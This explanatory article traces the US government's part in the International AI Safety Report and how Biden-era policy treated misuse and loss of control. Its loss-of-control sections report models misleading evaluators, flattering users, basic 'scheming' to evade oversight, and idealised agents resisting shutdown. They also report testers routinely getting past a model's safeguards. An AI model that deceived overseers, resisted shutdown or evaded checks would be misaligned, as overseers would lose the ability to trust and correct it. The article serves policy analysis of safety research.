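# The US government and the International AI Safety Report

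## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what does a government do in it?

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries, and what techniques exist for managing those risks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. About a hundred experts contribute to each full edition. Some write the report, and others sit on an Expert Advisory Panel that comments on the drafts. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members.

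The United States agreed to support the project when it began in November 2023, and had a nominee on the panel for the interim edition of May 2024 and the first full edition of January 2025. It is not among the countries listed in the February 2026 edition. What that change means depends on what a government does in the report, which is rather little.

### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 report

The report began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit chair's statement of 2 November, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), announced that the countries present had agreed to support a review of the capabilities and risks of "frontier AI", the summit's term for the most capable general models of the day. Twenty-nine countries, including the United States, and the European Union are listed as present. Britain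 commissioned Bengio and agreed to set up a secretariat. The plan already included much of the report's later design. The writers would summarise existing research without doing their own and would make no policy or regulatory recommendations, and a panel of country representatives would advise them.

On 1 February 2024, British ministers renamed the project the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety and announced the 32 members of its panel. The UK government's press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, as one inspiration for the report's principles.

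The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul, and credited 75 experts. The organisers had planned the full version for the last quarter of 2024, but it appeared on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, with 96 experts and the present name. By then Bengio had concluded that one volume a year could not keep up with the field, and his team added two shorter Key Updates. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out in October and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second update, announced in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, followed on 25 November and covered safeguards and risk management. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came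 out on 3 February 2026, ahead of the summit in India.

Britain has handled the report's administration throughout. The secretariat is based in its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and shares the work with staff at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal. The participating countries have agreed that Britain will provide the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The government calls its contribution "operational support" and gives no sum. People often call Britain the report's funder, which is a fair inference because British officials staff the secretariat.

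### General-purpose AI, misuse and loss of control

The International AI Safety Report defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes computer code and answers questions about chemistry qualifies, but a chess program is "narrow AI" according to the interim report's glossary. Bengio conceded in 2024 that no subgroup of AI has clear boundaries, but every edition has covered only general-purpose AI.

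The 2026 report sorts the risks of such systems into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are effects on society at large, such as changes to the labour market. Malicious use, or misuse, is deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI. It includes fraud, the manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report classes this as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability, because it does not require a human who intends the harm.

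The evidence for these two risks has differed from the start. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in real cyber operations. The interim report's experts could not agree on how likely loss of control was or when it might happen. By October 2025, a few studies had found models that recognised they were being tested and misled their evaluators, but the First Key Update noted that this evidence came mainly from laboratories. A nominee might therefore well want to change a sentence on loss of control.

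### The procedures of February 2024

The UK government published the rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which consists of 33 short numbered paragraphs of principles and procedures. Each nation present at the Bletchley summit may nominate one person to the panel, as may the United Nations. The OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, gained a seat for the 2025 report. Governments may nominate whomever they choose. For the interim report, Canada nominated its Chief Science Advisor, Japan a Sony executive, China a professor at its Academy of Sciences, and the United States a Commerce Department official. The procedures neither require nor forbid nominees to follow instructions from their governments. Membership is re-evaluated after each summit.

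The Chair picks the writers, and governments have no say in the choice. The panel should meet at least twice during the writing, with the Chair presiding, to give feedback on drafts. In the first round, its members commented on the scope early in the process and on the full text later. The secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

The Chair has final authority over the report's scope, the membership of the writing group, and the content, "including wording in the final version". For the 2026 report, Bengio's team consulted widely and then narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities. The team dropped the earlier coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but kept misuse and loss of control.

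Paragraph 11 bars the report from making any policy recommendations. A nominee cannot, for example, have the report call for AI models to be licensed or warn against licensing. This protects governments as much as it restrains them, because a panel that includes their nominees cannot recommend a law.

### An objection, followed through

Suppose that a draft contains the sentence "Society could lose control of general-purpose AI", with nothing after it. A nominee objects that this makes a disputed speculation look like a forecast. (The case is invented, though the interim report has a sentence much like it, which ends by noting that researchers debate the likelihood.)

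The nominee raises the point at a panel meeting, and the secretariat adds it to everyone else's comments. The Chair and the secretariat must then try to bring the panel to a consensus. The nominee has a good argument, because another paragraph of the procedures requires the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The obvious compromise is to add a clause about the disagreement, which probably settles most objections of this sort.

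But suppose the nominee wants the whole sentence removed, and a colleague from another country finds even the compromise too weak. There is then no consensus, so the Chair decides without a vote. The size of a country's AI industry gives its nominee no extra weight, and the Chair may side with one person against all the others, or with nobody. In this case he keeps the sentence with the added clause.

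The near-final text then goes back to the panel. If the nominee still disagrees, the secretariat must offer to note the differing view in a footnote or appendix to the report, but the disputed sentence stays as the Chair left it. The nominee cannot delay publication. The procedures do not provide for resigning in protest, though a government can stop sending a nominee.

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the panel, used the right to a printed note twice in the interim report, under the heading "Differing views" at the back. In the first note, he objected that the general tone was "excessively negative" and could leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In the second, he asked that future editions assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem, and that they cover human rights assessments, which he considered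 a significant omission. No other nominee, including the American, has a note there, and the tables of contents of the 2025 and 2026 reports list no such section. This is weak evidence that the panel agreed, since a note can also appear as a footnote and a nominee can drop an objection.

### No vote and no signature

The 33 paragraphs do not provide for governments to approve anything. Delegations do not vote on the text, sign it or meet to adopt it. In the IPCC, the climate body that helped to inspire the report, governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI have an Advisory Council, which could amend a report's wording by a two-thirds majority and would approve the final version, explicitly to encourage political buy-in.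 Bengio's panel gives governments no comparable control over the text, and in exchange none of them is responsible for its content.

A later version of the procedures could have changed this, since the 2024 text applies only to the interim report and the full report that followed, and calls for a review before any further ones. But the UK government's official page for the panel and its rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), logs only the original publication and an update to the list of members on 4 July 2025. Revised procedures might exist unpublished, but the 2026 report's account of the process makes a new approval step very unlikely. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society, and the writers and the Chair took up comments "where appropriate". By that account, the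 panel "provided technical feedback only", a phrase that first appeared in the First Key Update, so its role had, if anything, become smaller.

### What backing amounts to

The disclaimers fit this arrangement. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, repeated the interim report's statement that the text does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor, or any government that supported its development. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, loosened this slightly to "does not necessarily represent", and the 2026 report kept the new wording. The added word allows for a government that agrees with the findings, but the disclaimer still commits no one to them.

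No government could dictate a change to the 2025 report. British officials have gone further and stated that governments had no influence over its content. Taken literally, that is too strong, because several of the panel members who commented on the drafts were government officials.

However, according to the panel's membership notice, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". For example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) summarises the findings and names the Australian on the panel. The procedures contain no such duty, and the notice sets no deadline or penalty, so a government can choose not to promote the report. Still, this is the one part of membership that might embarrass an administration that disliked the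 findings, because it would have to promote them publicly at home, whereas its nominee could comment on drafts in private.

The organisers' release for the 2026 report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP), says the report is "backed by" a panel of nominated representatives. A government therefore backs the report by nominating someone and appearing in the list. This implies some willingness to be associated with the report, but not agreement with any finding or policy. Thirty countries backed the January 2025 report in this sense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) puts the number at 29 for the 2026 edition.

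## Who represented the United States in 2024 and January 2025?

Both the interim report and the 2025 report list Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce as the American member of the panel. He belonged to it from the start. TechRound, a British technology news site, counted him among its notable members when it covered the February 2024 launch. Khan was a policy adviser to the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, though the reports list only his employer.

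### Saif Khan's post and background

In December 2023, a few weeks after the Bletchley summit, Khan's title was Senior Advisor to the Secretary for Critical and Emerging Technologies. After leaving government, he joined the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP's profile, *Saif Khan*, gives his government title as Counselor to the Secretary for the same subjects, which sounds slightly more senior, and describes him as her "principal advisor and coordinator on AI policy". The profile has no dates, so he may have been promoted while the report was under way, or the two titles may describe much the same job.

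Khan has two degrees in physics and one in law. Before that job, he spent a decade as an intellectual property lawyer at a law firm and at technology companies including Hewlett-Packard, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At CSET he studied the supply chains for advanced chips and how the United States and its allies could use export controls to keep their lead over China. He later worked on technology at the White House National Security Council. He also advised the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party and was a visiting professor at ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, which lists export controls, supply chains and "technology diplomacy" among his fields.

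Khan specialised in the hardware behind AI and who gets to buy it, not in AI safety research, though he could probably follow a technical draft better than most officials. He has kept to that subject since, and IFP's list of his work for late 2025 includes reports on whether the United States should sell Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

Khan (2023) gives the fullest account of his work at Commerce in *Statement of Saif Khan*, which described the department's AI work to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 13 December 2023. He said the new US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) would write guidelines for evaluating AI models and provide places to test the most advanced ones. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. The department's export control bureau had tightened its rules on advanced chips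 that October and would survey American developers about how they built their models and kept them secure. Other officials were drafting a rule to show the government which foreign customers used American cloud services to develop advanced AI.

Khan, the US nominee, already had to make policy on several of the report's questions, such as how to test a frontier model. He told the committee that even the technology's creators were warning of "its profound risks". His written statement did not mention loss of control, biological weapons or the international report. IFP's profile of him also omits his seat on the panel, which suggests it was a small part of his work.

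### How the American choice compares

Governments were free to choose their nominees, and their choices differed widely. The table sorts the 30 countries' nominees by the affiliations given in the two editions, supplemented by the fuller job titles in the UK government's panel list of July 2025. It leaves out the international organisations.

| Nominee's affiliation | Interim report, May 2024 | 2025 report |
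|---|---|---|
| Government department or national science adviser | 10 | 11 |
| State agency or authority | 4 | 4 |
| University or research institute | 9 | 8 |
| Company | 3 | 3 |
| Advisory council, policy centre or similar body | 4 | 4 |

On this count, 14 of the 30 were serving officials in May 2024 and 15 in January 2025. The only difference is Italy's Andrea Monti, whose affiliation changed from a university to the office of a government undersecretary. A few placements are debatable. The 2024 "research institute" row includes an Australian who then worked at CSIRO, a federal science agency, and China's nominee belongs to a state academy. The July 2025 list gives South Korea's nominee the job title of Nigeria's nominee, evidently a copying error, so he is counted here under his actual job, as a Seoul professor.

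The United States was not unusual in sending an official. Britain, France and Canada also sent officials, while China, India and South Korea sent academics. Only Japan, Mexico and the Philippines nominated people from companies. The United States and 27 of the other 29 countries kept the same representative for both editions, while Britain and Kenya changed theirs.

Khan stands out a little among the officials because his job was to advise a cabinet secretary on what to do. Britain, Canada and New Zealand all nominated science advisers, who tell ministers what the evidence shows. Khan's nearest counterpart was probably Nigeria's Olubunmi Ajala, a technical adviser to the minister responsible for the digital economy.

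### Did Khan speak for the US government?

The organisers' terms leave it unclear whether panel members spoke for their governments. The UK government's procedures call them "nominated representatives", while Bengio's interim report calls them experts whom governments nominated. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes Bronwyn Fox as "Australia's representative" on the panel for the 2025 report, though she had moved from CSIRO to the University of New South Wales between the two editions and kept her seat. It would be odd to treat a university professor's comments on a draft as the Australian government's position, whatever her title on the panel.

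The inference is stronger for Khan, who worked directly for a member of the cabinet and coordinated her AI policy. He knew the department's position and had helped to make it. An official in that role would be unlikely to send an international body comments that contradicted the secretary, and would normally check anything sensitive with colleagues first. His comments were therefore probably close to the Commerce Department's view. It is much less certain that they also reflected the views of the White House, the State Department or the intelligence agencies, since the procedures don't call for a nominee to consult the rest of the government.

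All of this is inferred from Khan's job, because the two editions do not print the panel's comments on drafts. He may have sent pages of objections or only a few corrections about chips. There is also no sign that anyone gave him formal instructions.

### Paul Christiano, a former adviser

The interim report lists a second person with a US government job, Paul Christiano, as a senior adviser, with a note that he contributed before taking up his post at US AISI. Christiano is one of the best-known researchers in AI safety. He ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

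Raimondo named him US AISI's head of AI safety on 16 April 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The interim report came out the following month. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's longer version of the announcement, his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities that matter for national security.

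The note separates Christiano's two roles. Bengio appointed the senior advisers, as he did the writers, and Christiano advised as an independent researcher, so his contribution is not evidence of the US government's views. A similar note appears beside the name of Pascale Fung, a computer scientist who had left for Meta. The reason for her note is fairly clear, since Bengio had kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. The organisers presumably added Christiano's so that the United States would not seem to have a second representative.

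The 2025 report does not list Christiano, though it still lists Fung, with her note. David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research agency, advised on both editions, so a government job did not by itself disqualify an adviser. The organisers gave no reason for Christiano's absence, but the most likely explanation is that he did no work on the new text after joining US AISI.

His appointment put two people with inside knowledge of the report in the same department. Khan sat on the panel, and Christiano had advised the report's writers and now tested models for some of the dangers it described. They may well have discussed the drafts, though no published document shows that they did.

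### The "Differing views" appendix

Khan could have recorded an American objection in the interim report's appendix, but the only two entries there are from Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe, one on the report's gloomy tone and the other on its omissions. In the entry on omissions, he also asked that future editions cover the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce risks to society, alongside technical fixes. He didn't dispute any finding about misuse or loss of control in either entry.

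Seoighe, like Khan, was a serving official, at Ireland's state research funding agency, and still dissented in print. Khan could have done the same, but the consequences would have been more serious for him. Journalists would probably have reported an American note against the section on loss of control as a US government position, regardless of any disclaimer, whereas few people outside the panel would see an Irish note about tone as diplomatically significant.

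The absence of an American entry in the appendix shows that Khan did not press any objection that far, but he may still have disagreed with some findings. He may have raised objections that the writers addressed by changing the text, or lost an argument and dropped it. The department may also have preferred to say nothing in public. The contributors, including Khan, stated in both editions that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

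The wording of the interim report also gave officials less reason to dissent. Its executive summary lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and society's loss of control over AI as risks that "could emerge", and adds that researchers debate how likely they are. Both officials who thought loss of control was far-fetched and those who were deeply worried about it could accept this wording, so Khan's silence is not evidence of either view.

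The 2025 report, which allowed dissent only in footnotes, offers even less evidence. Seoighe was still on the panel but has no appendix entry this time, perhaps because the new edition satisfied him or because he saw little point in repeating himself.

### Nine days into the new administration

The 2025 report was finished on 5 December 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. The UK government published it on 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump took office. Khan was still listed as the US nominee.

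During those eight weeks, Bengio added a Chair's note to the front of the report about OpenAI's new model, o3, whose test results, announced in December, were far better than he had expected. The note also mentions R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January, so he was still editing that month. He warned readers that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished, and that they should read the risk assessments with this in mind. He added nothing about the change of government in Washington.

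The list records who had advised on the report, and Khan had done so. But by the date of publication, readers could no longer learn much from it about the government of the day. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reported on 24 January that Trump had already repealed Biden's executive order on AI and had signalled that he would review all of the previous administration's guidance on AI. Much of the work that Khan had described to Congress was based on that order. The firm thought the two administrations might agree, unusually, on keeping advanced AI out of the hands of foreign adversaries, which was Khan's earlier specialism.

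Khan had very probably left the department by then, since advisers to a cabinet secretary usually leave when the secretary does. His published profiles do not give the date he left.

American backing for the 2025 report is therefore evidence about the Biden administration, which chose Khan as its nominee and employed him while the panel commented on the drafts. The Trump administration inherited his listing and could hardly have influenced the main text, which the writers had finished more than six weeks before the inauguration. That it did not remove Khan's name in nine days is not a sign of approval. Its first regular chance to choose its own nominee was the review of the panel's membership due after the Paris summit of February 2025. By July, a different Commerce Department official had replaced Khan on the list.

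## How did the Biden administration use the findings on misuse and loss of control?

The Biden administration had the interim report for its last eight months in office, but the 2025 report came out too late for its officials to cite. US documents from the period cover much the same dangers as the interim report but rarely mention it, and they discuss misuse in far more detail than loss of control.

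The evidence changed quickly between the two editions. All the test results below date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones researchers tested.

### Cyberattacks

The interim International AI Safety Report, published in May 2024, found that general-purpose AI made cyberattacks cheaper and reduced the skill they required, and could help scale up simple methods such as tricking people into handing over passwords. It found "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate the sophisticated work that might give attackers an advantage over defenders.

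In one experiment in the interim report, a novice hacker gives a model some security textbooks and points it at a website. The model tries one attack after another until something works, then sends the novice the details. Models could do this against a very insecure site, but they failed at operations with many steps, which require planning ahead.

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government published, found that attackers were "beginning to use" general-purpose AI and called the risks growing but limited. State-sponsored hacking groups had reportedly used AI to translate technical papers, study known software flaws and write scripts.

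Most of the new evidence came from tests. DARPA, the US military's research agency, and its health counterpart ARPA-H ran an AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find, exploit and fix flaws in real open source software without human help. On this challenge, OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, detected 79 per cent of the flaws, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-4o, released four months earlier. Google's Big Sleep system also found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, which was then repaired.

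Other results were more modest. The best score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 10 to 17.5 per cent between March and June 2024. Without hints, models solved no exercise that took the best human teams more than 11 minutes. No published system had yet broken into a real network on its own.

The writers also warned that such scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model may have seen the solutions to an exercise during training, which makes it look more capable than it is. But the scores usually ignore near misses, which a moderately skilled human could turn into a successful attack. The writers still could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more overall. They thought attackers would gain if AI automated the tasks of an attack but not the matching defences, or if defenders such as hospitals adopted the new tools too slowly.

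### Biological and chemical weapons

On biological weapons, the interim report focused on "uplift", meaning how much more AI helps a malicious person than an ordinary internet search would. It concluded that the systems of the time did not "present a clear current threat". Few studies had measured uplift, and their results were mixed. None had tested whether a model helps with practical laboratory work, which has historically required specialised skills.

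The International AI Safety Report also questioned the measurements. Nobody had established how much extra access to information would be dangerous, or whether statistical significance was a sensible test of it. (A small study can miss a real uplift because the result isn't statistically significant.) The report did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, because there was too little scientific work on them.

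The 2025 report added chemical weapons and expressed more concern. Its most striking evidence came from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, in which evaluators rated o1's plans for producing biological threats above plans by experts with PhDs 72 per cent of the time. The model's plans included details that they could not find online. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and raised its rating of the biological risk from low to medium. Tests of several earlier models had found no significant improvement over plans made with the internet alone.

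These are some of the results that the writers used to compare older and newer models:

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws detected in the AI Cyber Challenge | 21% (GPT-4o) | 79% (o1) |
| Cybench hacking exercises | 10% (Claude 3 Opus) | 17.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Correct answers about releasing a biological weapon | 15% (GPT-4o) | 80% (o1) |
| Laboratory instructions preferred to those of PhD experts | 55% (GPT-4) | 80% (o1) |

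The biological results cover only written answers. OpenAI did not assess whether o1 helps novices, and nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work with a model's guidance. The model's instructions sometimes left out crucial safety information, such as a warning that a step would produce an explosive substance. Someone with a good plan would still have to obtain the materials, make the weapon and release it. State weapons programmes with far greater resources have failed at the later stages.

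Much of the evidence about malicious actors and the technical difficulties they face is secret, and the 2025 report advised policymakers to combine public research with classified work on threats. The report was written without access to such classified work, but the US government had access to it, so American officials may have had reasons for concern that no edition could publish.

### Loss of control

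The interim report found broad agreement that the AI systems of May 2024 posed no significant risk of loss of control. Experts disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The disagreement was hard to settle because there was no accepted method for estimating the likelihood.

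The evidence then was indirect. Chatbots often shifted their stated opinions to match the user's, whether or not the user was right, because this led to better feedback. Mathematical studies of idealised AI agents, which plan and pursue goals on their own, found that many would resist being switched off or accumulate resources, since both help with almost any goal. But most of these studies assumed that the agent's goal was random, whereas developers have much influence over what a model learns to pursue. Better training and oversight had also made some of the more capable models easier to control.

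The 2025 report distinguishes between two questions, whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control and whether they will do so if they can. A system might undermine control because someone instructed it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers and users.

The International AI Safety Report described "modest advancement" since May in the abilities AI systems would need to escape human control. An outside research organisation commissioned by OpenAI to test o1 reported that the model had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", which means pursuing a goal by evading human oversight. Experts still agreed that no existing system could escape human control. The report could not rule out that systems would gain the necessary abilities within several years if progress was extremely rapid, but considered this unlikely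 otherwise.

The evidence on loss of control was harder to interpret. In one study, people with limited time rated a model's summaries of texts, and the model learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate. Some contained invented quotations that the raters believed. The study shows that training can reward deception by accident, but writing misleading summaries is very different from escaping human control. Most research on the more worrying case, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, had used artificial settings.

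Experts were still divided about loss of control in January 2025. The International AI Safety Report described the middle group as seeing a "modest-likelihood" risk, where the interim report had said "low-likelihood". This small change in wording was in the same direction as the evidence. In the eight months between the two reports, the case for concern had grown considerably for misuse but only slightly for loss of control.

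### The Seoul ministerial statement

The clearest American acknowledgement of the report is in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which the United States made jointly with 26 other countries and the European Union. The statement is dated 22 May, the month the interim report came out. In it, the ministers "note the publication" of the interim report and say they look forward to the full version.

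In diplomatic language, to "note" something is to acknowledge that it exists. The ministers used a more approving verb in the preceding paragraph, where they "commend" South Korea and Britain for co-chairing the summit. They did not endorse any finding, but they did resolve to work together "to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk", which is the closest the Biden administration came in this statement to promising continued support.

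The ministers treated misuse and loss of control almost equally. They warned in one paragraph of "severe risks" from models that could help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and in the next of "such severe risks" from models that might "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They asked for more empirical data on highly autonomous systems, which fits the uncertainty in the interim report. They did not list cyberattacks among the severe risks, so their text ranked loss of control above a danger for which there was better evidence.

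The ministers' list probably came from earlier government work and from the negotiations before the summit. The reference to chemical weapons suggests that the list did not come from the interim report, which had declined to assess those weapons.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, had already made loss of control part of US policy, at least as part of a definition. The order gave three examples of how a powerful general model might threaten security. It might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight".

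Loss of control had almost disappeared by the time officials turned the order into practical advice. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), issued in July, is the first draft of NIST's voluntary guidance for developers (AI 800-1). It quotes the order's full definition of these models in a footnote but covers only deliberate misuse. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, discussed the document at an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She said it was about "how do we prevent the deliberate misuse of these systems" and gave cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as examples.

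Under the draft's procedure, a developer first lists the people who might misuse a planned model, such as a terrorist group that wants a pathogen. The developer then estimates how much the model would help them compared with the tools they already have, decides how much risk is unacceptable, tests the model, and adds safeguards before release. Because every step starts from a malicious human, the procedure doesn't cover a model that evades its developers without anyone telling it to.

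The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about loss of control, welcomed the draft guidelines on misuse risk, but its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) pointed to the need for future guidance on accidents and misalignment. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

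The U.S. AI Safety Institute published its revised draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025, while Raimondo was still in office. The institute added an appendix of about 16 pages on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse. It also added a footnote excluding "risks from accidental AI harms to public safety", a category that would include most loss of control.

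A smaller edit suggests the same thing. The July list of misuses included models that "aid deception and obfuscation", which looks like a remnant of the order's clause about evading human control, rewritten as something that people do with AI. The equivalent list in January omits this item.

A document about misuse can reasonably leave out other risks, and the institute acknowledged in both drafts that it was not covering everything. But there was no companion document on loss of control. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), an October list of the department's achievements, includes guidance on generative AI and on misuse, and a request for information about AI models in chemistry and biology, but no guidance on loss of control.

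The institute's two drafts of AI 800-1 resemble the International AI Safety Report in places. Both the drafts and the report aim to measure the extra risk that a model adds to what malicious people can already do, and both warn that a model's good test scores do not prove a real-world danger. But the drafts' introductions cite American laws and presidential directives as the basis for the guidance, not the international report.

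### The memorandum, the open-weight report and the San Francisco meeting

The other documents are broader and cover either risk in less detail. On 21 May 2024, Raimondo released US AISI's strategic vision as the Seoul summit began. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* describes plans to test models for "potential and emerging risks" and to build an international network of safety institutes. The announcement does not mention the interim report, although Bengio's team had produced it for the same summit.

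Biden's National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 put the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the centre of the government's testing of advanced models. One of its instructions, as quoted by the institute, was to advise developers on "risks to safety, security, and trustworthiness", which is broad enough to include loss of control. The institute cited the memorandum as one source of its authority for AI 800-1, so its decision to concentrate on misuse was at least partly its own.

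The Commerce Department also published a report in 2024 on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify because the developer has released the numerical values learned in training. In its October list, the department credited experts, other interested parties and hundreds of public comments for the report's content. The list also has a section on international work, which covers the Bletchley and Seoul summits and the planned network of institutes but leaves out the international report. This is a little surprising, since the department employed the American member of the panel. Officials probably thought of the report as a British project, and the list was meant to promote American ones.

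The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November. Its ten members agreed a joint statement on risk assessment, which NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch (2024) summarises. Assessments should be "actionable", "transparent", "comprehensive", "multistakeholder", "iterative" and "reproducible". These criteria concern how to assess risks and do not favour one risk over another. NIST also lists the earlier agreements that the members were building on, including the Bletchley Declaration and the G7's work on AI. The list does not name the report, though it may be covered by the phrase "other relevant international AI safety initiatives" at the end.

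The table compares these documents. For the strategic vision, the open-weight report, the memorandum and the joint statement, the entries follow official descriptions.

| Document | Date | Misuse | Loss of control | The international report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic vision | 21 May 2024 | Not singled out | Not singled out | No mention |
| Seoul ministerial statement | 22 May 2024 | Severe risk (chemical and biological weapons) | Severe risk (evading human oversight) | "We note the publication" |
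| AI 800-1, first draft | July 2024 | The whole subject | Only in a quoted definition | Not given as a basis |
| Open-weight report | 2024 | Not singled out | Not singled out | No mention |
| National Security Memorandum | 24 October 2024 | Within a general instruction on safety and security | Within the same instruction | No mention |
| San Francisco joint statement | November 2024 | Not singled out | Not singled out | Not among the named initiatives |
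| AI 800-1, second draft | January 2025 | The whole subject, with two new appendices | Accidental harms excluded | Not given as a basis |

### Did loss of control get the same weight?

In definitions and diplomatic statements, the administration gave loss of control roughly the same weight as misuse. In its practical work, it did not.

Raimondo, for example, acknowledged near the beginning of her San Francisco speech, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, that some experts feared AI could "go off the rails and lead to our extinction". But she described US AISI as "laser focused" on risks to national security and public safety, and she wanted to keep dangerous AI away from "malicious non-state actors". According to TIME, it was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who raised loss of control as a serious concern in a panel discussion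 at the event.

The new programmes followed the same priorities. US AISI was to lead a taskforce on testing models for national security, and NIST said its subjects would include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. At the San Francisco meeting, governments and foundations announced over $11 million for research, all of it on synthetic content such as faked sexual images and impersonation. The network's first joint test examined Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in different languages, so it had little to do with misuse or loss of control.

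One partial exception was the American and British institutes' joint testing of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. TIME reported that they examined its biological and cyber capabilities, its safeguards, and its performance on software and development tasks. The last category has some bearing on loss of control, because the 2025 report lists the ability to develop AI among the capabilities that could help a system undermine human control. But the finding that attracted attention was about misuse. Testers could "routinely" get around the safeguards meant to stop the model from answering harmful requests.

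There are good arguments for this order of priorities. The interim report recorded broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, and experts had no accepted way of estimating the future risk. Work on misuse was easier to organise because the government already employed specialists in weapons and hacking. Kelly told the CSIS audience that US AISI was drawing on experts in defence, intelligence, homeland security and energy.

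But weak evidence cannot be the whole explanation. The interim report had found no clear current threat from AI in biology either, and the administration still wrote detailed guidance on it. It was willing to prepare for a serious danger before there was proof, as long as the danger came from a human enemy. The 2025 report made a similar argument for preparing for loss of control. It warned that if progress was very fast, waiting until the risk was clear might not leave enough time to deal with it. It also noted that preparation has costs and that the risk might never materialise.

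Putting misuse first was therefore reasonable given the evidence in 2024. Having no guidance on loss of control is harder to defend, because the president's own order had named it as a threat and US AISI's head of safety, Paul Christiano, was an expert on it.

### Can any American policy be traced to the report?

The Biden administration probably did not base its policies on the report's findings about misuse and loss of control. A citation would show influence, as would an idea that appeared in American documents only after the report introduced it, but the main ideas are older than the report. Biden signed his executive order before the Bletchley summit commissioned the report, and the order already covered weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. The guidance on misuse, the rules requiring developers to report on their most powerful models, and much of US AISI's work followed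 from the order.

Where American documents and the report agree, they probably had common sources. Both drew on a small field of researchers and on tests by the same few companies. For example, the practice of comparing a model with an internet search came from studies that US AISI staff could read without relying on the report.

The report may have had some influence in private, since Khan and Christiano had both contributed to it and could have used something they learned without citing it. Neither is known to have said he did, and both had plenty of other sources.

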